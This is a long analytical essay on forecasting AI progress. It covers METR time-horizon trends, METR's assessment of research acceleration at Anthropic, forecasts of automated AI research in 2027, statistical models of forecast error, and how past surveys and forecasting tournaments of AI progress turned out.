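The objection about impossible tasks is much stronger. An employee may ask for something no one could deliver, perhaps because the data don't exist, whereas test makers try to remove such tasks. Suppose a share q of all tasks is impossible. An agent then needs a success rate of 0.8/(1 − q) on the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope found earlier for GPT-5, the measured time horizons shrink as follows.

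| Share of impossible tasks | 80% time horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% time horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 39 | 1.8 |

If 20% of requests were bad, no AI could reach an 80% success rate on tasks of any length. So a modest share of bad requests could produce most of Naam's gap, but nobody has published the actual share.

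The 50% time horizon is a better measure because impossible tasks hardly affect it. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on tests is 40 hours, about 17 times as long. Even if 19% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon on tests would still be nearly ten times as long.

Some of the gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times newcomers, so two hours of work for an experienced OpenAI researcher might count as much more on its scale. OpenAI's researchers may also have used weaker models for some of their work. These differences could plausibly shrink the gap several-fold but are unlikely to eliminate it.

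### A lower level or slower growth

Forecasters can correct fairly easily for a time horizon that is shorter on real work than on tests, if the ratio stays constant. If it is always 33 times shorter, real work is five doublings behind, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, so forecasters could keep the trend and add 18 months to every date. But if the time horizon grows more slowly on real work than on tests, the delay gets longer every month and no fixed correction works.

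OpenAI's own figures give mixed evidence about growth. The rise from 23% to 46% multiplied the odds of success by 2.85, and with GPT-5's slope one doubling of the time horizon multiplies them by 1.76. That makes

ln 2.85 / ln 1.76 ≈ 1.85 doublings

in seven months, or one every 3.8 months. This is almost the pace METR found on tests, although the slope for real work may be different.

Naam's estimate of slower growth could still be correct, because he starts in June, and most of the improvement since March may have come in the spring. But impossible tasks could also make growth look slower. Once agents complete nearly all the possible short tasks, better models can't fix the remaining failures, so the 80% time horizon stops growing even while success on longer tasks keeps rising. There is therefore strong evidence that AI is worse at real work than at tests, but only weak evidence that it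 is improving more slowly there.

Both results concern tasks that someone has already defined. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote, and METR found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about its agents' success rates, but it gave METR unusual access. METR staff, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR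 did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

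| Analysis of AECI | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR found that most alternative assumptions about how task difficulty varies fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is the better guide. The lower end of that range shows hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

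METR had evidence beyond AECI, but reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover material including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the redactions mean outsiders can check only the AECI analysis and have to take the rest on trust. METR is also under some pressure, since it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, and one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

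Outsiders also received the figures late. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

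### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

More code suggests that researchers are getting more done. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

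*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, suggests that large-scale training of reasoning models, rather than coding agents, may explain why Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. When the frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024, the change appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Both companies may have gained from the same kind of training, with Anthropic gaining later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

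If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's frontier has sped up once and Anthropic has caught up with it. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, but METR offers two others. The tests may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks. All three explanations are compatible with some help from AI.

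Part of the acceleration might also be a single jump that came with Mythos, a family of larger Anthropic models. With public models alone, a jump followed by the old pace is a reasonable reading, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) refitted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with both a jump and a change of slope, and got a new slope 1.63 times the old one.

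A similar dispute followed METR's report of 24 November on a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that two years of ordinary human research may have taken effect at once, after a long period in which OpenAI had failed to scale up the text-prediction stage of training. Such a backlog can produce a jump only once, so extending the steep part of the curve would be a mistake.

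### From one fast year to a forecast for 2027

Several forecasters started from METR's estimate to make much longer forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the pace of progress. She had not taken part in METR's assessment or seen the redacted material.

Progress comes from training compute and more efficient algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

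Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

algorithmic progress = labour^(1/2) · experiment compute^(1/2).

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the present figure to about ten. Every researcher would in effect do ten days' work each day.

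The result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. Tripling the pace would take about 5 times as much labour if the exponent for labour were 0.7, and about 39 times as much if it were 0.3. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but they voted with emoji reactions and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up the research that produces even better AI. In a naive extrapolation, AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, within a year.

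The AI Futures Project gives dates for AI milestones. The main one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. METR's two estimates, 2 and 80%, give nearly the same number if the 80% is a share on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Replacing the 2 with 1.3 or 3 would give 1.2 or 2.4.

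| Method | Expected date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported help from AI | mid-2028 |

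All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The dates in the table mostly fall within a year of each other, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks. The methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would move several of the dates together.

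The February date is especially fragile. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Keeping only the runs that reach it selects the model's most unusual settings, and such an unlikely result could equally mean that the model is wrong, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. When they also require a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast moves later.

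### Earlier automation or self-sustaining acceleration

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that these forecasts tend to combine. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on its own until it produces superintelligence, and says this "could go either way".

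A self-sustaining acceleration needs a strong feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks recent evidence supports the first link well and the last one slightly. He is more worried about the middle link, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Computing power has not stopped the pace of progress from doubling already, but he thinks it could still limit progress later.

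In a simple version of the loop, each unit of progress leads to r further units. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this version puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. One unit of progress would then lead to a total of only 1.11 to 1.25 units. Naam made this estimate before METR's report, which is a reason to raise it, though nobody can tell from the public evidence whether r has come close to 1.

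The most doubtful assumption in the forecasts for 2027 is that the acceleration will keep compounding. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration has a wide range, but it is based on a year of measurements. AI's share of that acceleration is less certain, because the evidence is largely hidden and other explanations fit well. Compounding requires both the estimate and the share attributed to AI to be roughly right. It also requires each further improvement to speed up research again, which one year of faster progress can't establish.

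Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. The table shows how much progress would follow in three cases, measured in years at the old pace.

| Lead time | Pace falls back to the old one | Pace stays at twice the old one | Pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |

After three months, the gap between steady and compounding progress is only about two and a half weeks of progress at the old pace, far too little to detect with ECI or the time horizon. After two years, the gap is nearly five years of progress at the old pace.

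## Why forecasts get worse the further ahead they look

Long forecasts would be less reliable than short ones even if AI's rate of progress never changed. A forecaster has to estimate that rate from a limited record, and any error in the estimate has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast looks. A longer forecast also leaves more time for surprises that change the outcome.

### Accumulated shocks and an uncertain slope

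Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the result in a few lines. Let y be the logarithm of some quantity, such as the time horizon. In each step (say, a quarter of a year) y rises by a fixed drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The shocks are independent and average zero. Their variance is K², so K is the size of a typical shock. An unusually good quarter raises the level permanently, because the next quarter's growth starts from the higher level.

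The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average change over the last m steps. Call the estimate μ̂. The forecast for a lead time of τ steps is the current level plus τ · μ̂, and its error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks.

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the future shocks contribute τK². An average of m past changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

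error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from surprises that haven't happened yet. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, but the typical error it causes grows only with the square root of the lead time. The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift, and the typical error it causes grows in direct proportion to the lead time. The table shows both for a forecaster with two years of quarterly data (m = 8).

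| Lead time | Future shocks (τ) | Uncertain slope (τ²/8) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1 | 0.125 | 1.1 K |
| 2 quarters | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 K |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 2.4 K |
| 2 years | 8 | 8 | 4.0 K |
| 4 years | 16 | 32 | 6.9 K |

Error in the estimated slope hardly matters one quarter ahead. It matters as much as the accumulated shocks when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, and more beyond that. Because y is a logarithm, an error in y multiplies or divides the quantity itself by some factor. If a typical quarterly shock is a factor of 1.3, the typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.3 after one quarter, 2.9 after two years and 6.2 after four.

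The forecaster also has to estimate K. This multiplies the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past steps. The factor is 1.4 for eight past steps and 2 for five.

### How the formula did on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyethylene and Japanese beer. For each one, they went back to a past year, used only the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

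The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than predicted at every lead time. Squared errors were about double the prediction, so a typical miss was about 40% larger. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. When they allowed for this carry-over, the model matched the errors well at almost every lead time.

Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record with enough data to test. If rates of improvement had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse, so most of these technologies must have improved at a fairly steady pace.

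AI may be less predictable than the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample, because the ones that improved faster also had larger shocks. AI time horizons have grown faster than any of those technologies improved, including the fastest, DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year. Extending their fitted line to a seven-month doubling time gives a typical yearly shock of a factor of 2.5. That figure is itself an extrapolation and deserves little weight, but it is a reason not to expect AI to be as predictable as polyethylene.

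The test also uses some hindsight that a forecaster in 1970 could not have had. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

The choice of forecasting rule seems to matter less than the technology being forecast. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules on 62 technologies. The rules included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units produced. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules.

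More complicated rules made worse forecasts. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Another rule with an extra parameter did badly when forecasting far ahead.

Their forecast for solar electricity shows how the expected error grows. Using data up to 2009, they predicted a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The range widened from a factor of two in either direction to a factor of about five.

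Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly because production tends to grow exponentially, so knowing cumulative production adds little to knowing the year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between trends therefore justifies more confidence only if the trends could fail separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the common argument that AI forecasts deserve more confidence when several trend lines agree, such as compute, test scores and task length, but all three depend on the same few companies continuing to expand.

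### What a small error in the slope does to METR's trend

METR put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The table uses METR's unrounded figures to show how much the time horizon would grow at each of these rates, and at METR's rates for models released since 2019 and since 2024.

| Doubling time | Growth in 90 days | Growth in 180 days | Growth in 540 days |
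|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (models since 2019) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 161 days (slow end of the interval) | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023) | 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 17-fold |
| 107 days (fast end of the interval) | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 33-fold |
| 88.6 days (models since 2024) | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 68-fold |

Within the interval, the fastest and slowest forecasts differ by about a fifth after 90 days and by a factor of more than three after 540 days. Including the other two starting dates increases the difference after 540 days to a factor of ten.

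The disagreement between two exponential forecasts is itself exponential. For doubling times d1 and d2, with d1 the shorter, the ratio of the forecasts after τ days is

2^(τ/d1 − τ/d2),

which doubles every d1 · d2 / (d2 − d1) days. For 88.6 and 196.5 days, that is every 161 days. A forecaster who can't decide between these two trends therefore has a range that grows almost as fast as AI does.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues are more confident in the slope of METR's trend than in any one model's time horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks shift all the models' results together.

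### A back-test from February 2025

A small back-test shows the slope error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, and METR published its seven-month doubling time the next month. The forecast starts from that model's time horizon of 60 minutes and applies the seven-month rate. All the measurements below come from the revised task set, so the change of tasks in January 2026 can't distort the comparison. "Miss" is the measured time horizon divided by the forecast. The last column repeats the calculation with a doubling time of 143 days, which Kwa and colleagues give for models from 2024 alone.

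| Model | Lead time | Forecast | Measured | Miss | Miss at 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 days | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 164 days | 102 minutes | 214 minutes | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 days | 146 minutes | 320 minutes | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 days | 185 minutes | 719 minutes | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Assuming a doubling every seven months, the forecast error grows from a factor of 1.7 after less than two months to a factor of 3.9 after nearly a year. GPT-5 was about seven months ahead of the forecast, and Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly fourteen months ahead.

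With the 143-day rate, the miss stays at around 1.5 for the first three models. This mostly looks like the result of a starting point that was too low, because a wrong slope would make the miss grow. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be a little low (the interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes), or o3 may have been unusually strong. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend.

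These four forecasts amount to one test, because they all start from the same measurement. The last row is also the least certain. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would reduce its miss from 3.9 to about 2.3. The figures in the other rows also date from before METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake, so they aren't strictly comparable with the last one. The published rate was clearly too slow, but the jump between the last two rows is too uncertain to draw much from.

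### Changes of slope, limits on inputs and feedback

The formula assumes that the slope never changes. If it can change, errors grow faster. Suppose the slope shifts by a random amount with variance q² in every step. A shift in the first step affects all τ steps, while a shift in the last step affects only one, so the shifts add

q²(1² + 2² + … + τ²) = q² · τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

to the error variance. This is 1 · q² for one quarter and 91 · q² for six, so the typical error from this source grows more than ninefold. The error from ordinary shocks grows only about 2.4-fold over the same period.

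Farmer and Lafond say that such processes are easy to construct, but they didn't need one to explain their cost data. AI's record is less reassuring, because the pace of progress at the frontier roughly doubled in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models. Nobody could have predicted that change from the earlier slope. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

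Uneven task difficulty might cause some apparent changes in the trend's slope, but the unevenness that Nguyen and Fithian found can't explain the recent acceleration. They found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so models should pass through that stretch quickly and then seem to slow down. Between the first GPT-4 (with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), a range that covers most of the easy stretch, the time horizon doubled about every 174 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, well beyond that stretch, it doubled about every 113 days. The easy stretch may therefore have hidden some of the acceleration.

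A forecast's interval can leave out much of the uncertainty if it assumes that the rate of growth won't change. Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), repeating the calculation many times with slightly altered data. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. When they used only the trend from 2024 and 2025, the estimate moved to 2027 or even late 2026, outside that interval. They say that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and from doubts about whether it applies to real work, neither of which the interval includes.

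Limits on inputs could move the date in the other direction. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the time horizon depends on training compute and on better algorithms, and researchers need compute for experiments to find those algorithms. From the fact that compute and time horizons had both grown exponentially, they derived a simple rule:

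future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth.

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would halve it. If time horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would then double every 14 months.

They applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer for distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. A forecast looking three months ahead, made before the slowdown, would not change.

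The evidence for the rule is modest. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose roughly as a power of compute, as the rule requires, though they levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive. Since 2024, time horizons have also grown faster without a matching rise in the growth of training compute, so the ratio in the rule isn't constant. Slower growth in compute would probably still slow progress, but the exact delays are only illustrations.

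The rule also assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. It therefore leaves out the feedback of AI speeding up AI research, which the evidence from Anthropic makes plausible. With this feedback, the drift μ would rise along with y, and a straight-line forecast would fall further behind each year. Limits on inputs could partly offset the feedback, but a forecaster has no reason to count on that. Both the limits and the feedback have much less effect over three months than over two years.

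### Why a three-month forecast can also fail

Although the absolute error grows with lead time, the error relative to the expected growth shrinks. Dividing the typical error by the expected growth μτ gives

(K/μ) · √(1/τ + 1/m).

With eight quarters of data, the typical forecast error as a share of expected growth is 1.06 K/μ one quarter ahead, 0.61 K/μ one year ahead and 0.43 K/μ four years ahead, where K is the typical size of a quarterly shock and μ is average quarterly growth. If shocks are about as large as a normal quarter's growth, the next quarter could easily bring no progress, or twice the usual amount. Over four years these shocks mostly average out. As long as the trend's slope stays the same, a longer forecast is therefore less accurate about AI's exact level but more reliable about whether AI will have clearly improved.

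Measurement error also makes forecasts less accurate, by as much for a forecast of one week as for one of two years. METR's 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. The difference between two independent measurements then has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings, which is how much the time horizon grows in three months if it doubles every 131 days. This somewhat overstates the error in the difference, because models tested on the same tasks share part of their error. Over 540 days the time horizon doubles about four times at that rate, so the same measurement error is much smaller relative to the growth.

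The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that the trend in METR's chart is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was plainly the better model, yet their intervals overlap substantially. The two 2023 versions of GPT-4 are an even clearer case. A seven-month doubling time applied to the March version's 3.5 minutes would have predicted 7.6 minutes for the November version, but METR measured 3.6. The seven-month rule was much too fast for 2023 and too slow for 2025, and the average rate over both periods was closer to the truth than the rate in either one.

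Near the top of the scale, a few tasks can change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but only 7 on private tasks, and most of that gap came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which it did especially well. METR also tested what would happen if all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes were counted as successes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

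The human completion times used to build the scale are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A correction of that size could cancel several months of apparent progress.

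Release dates cause a different kind of error. In the list of record-setting models that Ge and colleagues took from METR, the gaps between releases from May 2024 to November 2025 ranged from 29 to 104 days. At a doubling time of 131 days, the trend rises 1.7-fold in 104 days, while the best measured time horizon stays the same until the next release. On 19 November 2025 that horizon was a little under three hours, and five days later Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to nearly five. The success of a three-month forecast for that week would have depended on which day the forecaster chose. A release can also make longer forecasts wrong. Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and by the next month considered those about software engineering much too conservative.

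A short forecast that comes true is weak evidence about which curve is right. After 90 days, the forecasts from doubling times of 131 and 196 days differ by only 17%, while the difference between two independent measurements is typically uncertain by about 65%. A correct forecast three months ahead therefore supports the 196-day trend almost as much as the 131-day one. The gap between the forecasts would take about 540 days to reach twice the typical measurement error, and they would then differ by a factor of 2.6. Curves of quite different shapes can be just as hard to tell apart, and several of the eight that Epoch AI compared predicted later data about equally well.

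## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

The error formula applies to forecasts that extend a trend mechanically. Most published AI forecasts also involve judgement, and enough of them have reached their target dates since 2021 to compare with what happened. Most of these underestimated progress, and the exceptions came mainly from people who work in AI or follow it closely.

### Surveys of AI researchers

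Since 2016, a research project led by Katja Grace has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, which asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer in December 2024 was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

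AI Impacts also asks when unaided machines will outperform humans at every task. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second, six years later. A year after that, the date was 2047, according to Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but a twelve-year shift in a single year suggests that the earlier answers had not allowed for much that could plausibly happen.

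The wording of a question affects forecasts even more than news does. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour rather than machines that outperform people at every task, the median date was more than 69 years later, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so many respondents probably had no firm date in mind.

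The researchers surveyed in 2016 did slightly better than chance on the nearer milestones. Rethink Priorities checked those forecasts and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

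### Forecasting tournaments

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks from Hypermind, a crowd-forecasting platform. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but a Google model reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions, so the forecasters' ranges were too narrow as well as too low. The forecasters did somewhat better on two computer vision tests.

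Steinhardt discussed what to learn from the miss in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), and added in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he had talked to, himself included, had also underestimated progress. A commenter under *AI forecasting one year in* suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new tests. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly matching the rise on MATH. The commenter admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, and one well-chosen example is not enough to establish a base rate.

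In the larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subject, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what then happened in AI, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

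| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. Machines actually captured 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

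Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, because many concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The best tournament result came from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024, with forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of its 421 participants, who were mostly early in their careers and unusually optimistic about AI progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024.

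| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, before Tier 4 existed | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
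| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On Cybench, some participants hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would hesitate to report strong hacking scores. The revenue miss is more striking, because even these enthusiasts expected only about half the actual revenue. This was partly because they started from an old figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, the fastest growth participants mentioned, would have given only $19.2 billion.

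The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth that the panel expected in eight months had appeared within three weeks of the survey opening.

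### Forecasters who scored themselves

Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, joined LEAP in August 2025. He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Two of his other forecasts look about right, but his figure for AI revenue may turn out too high.

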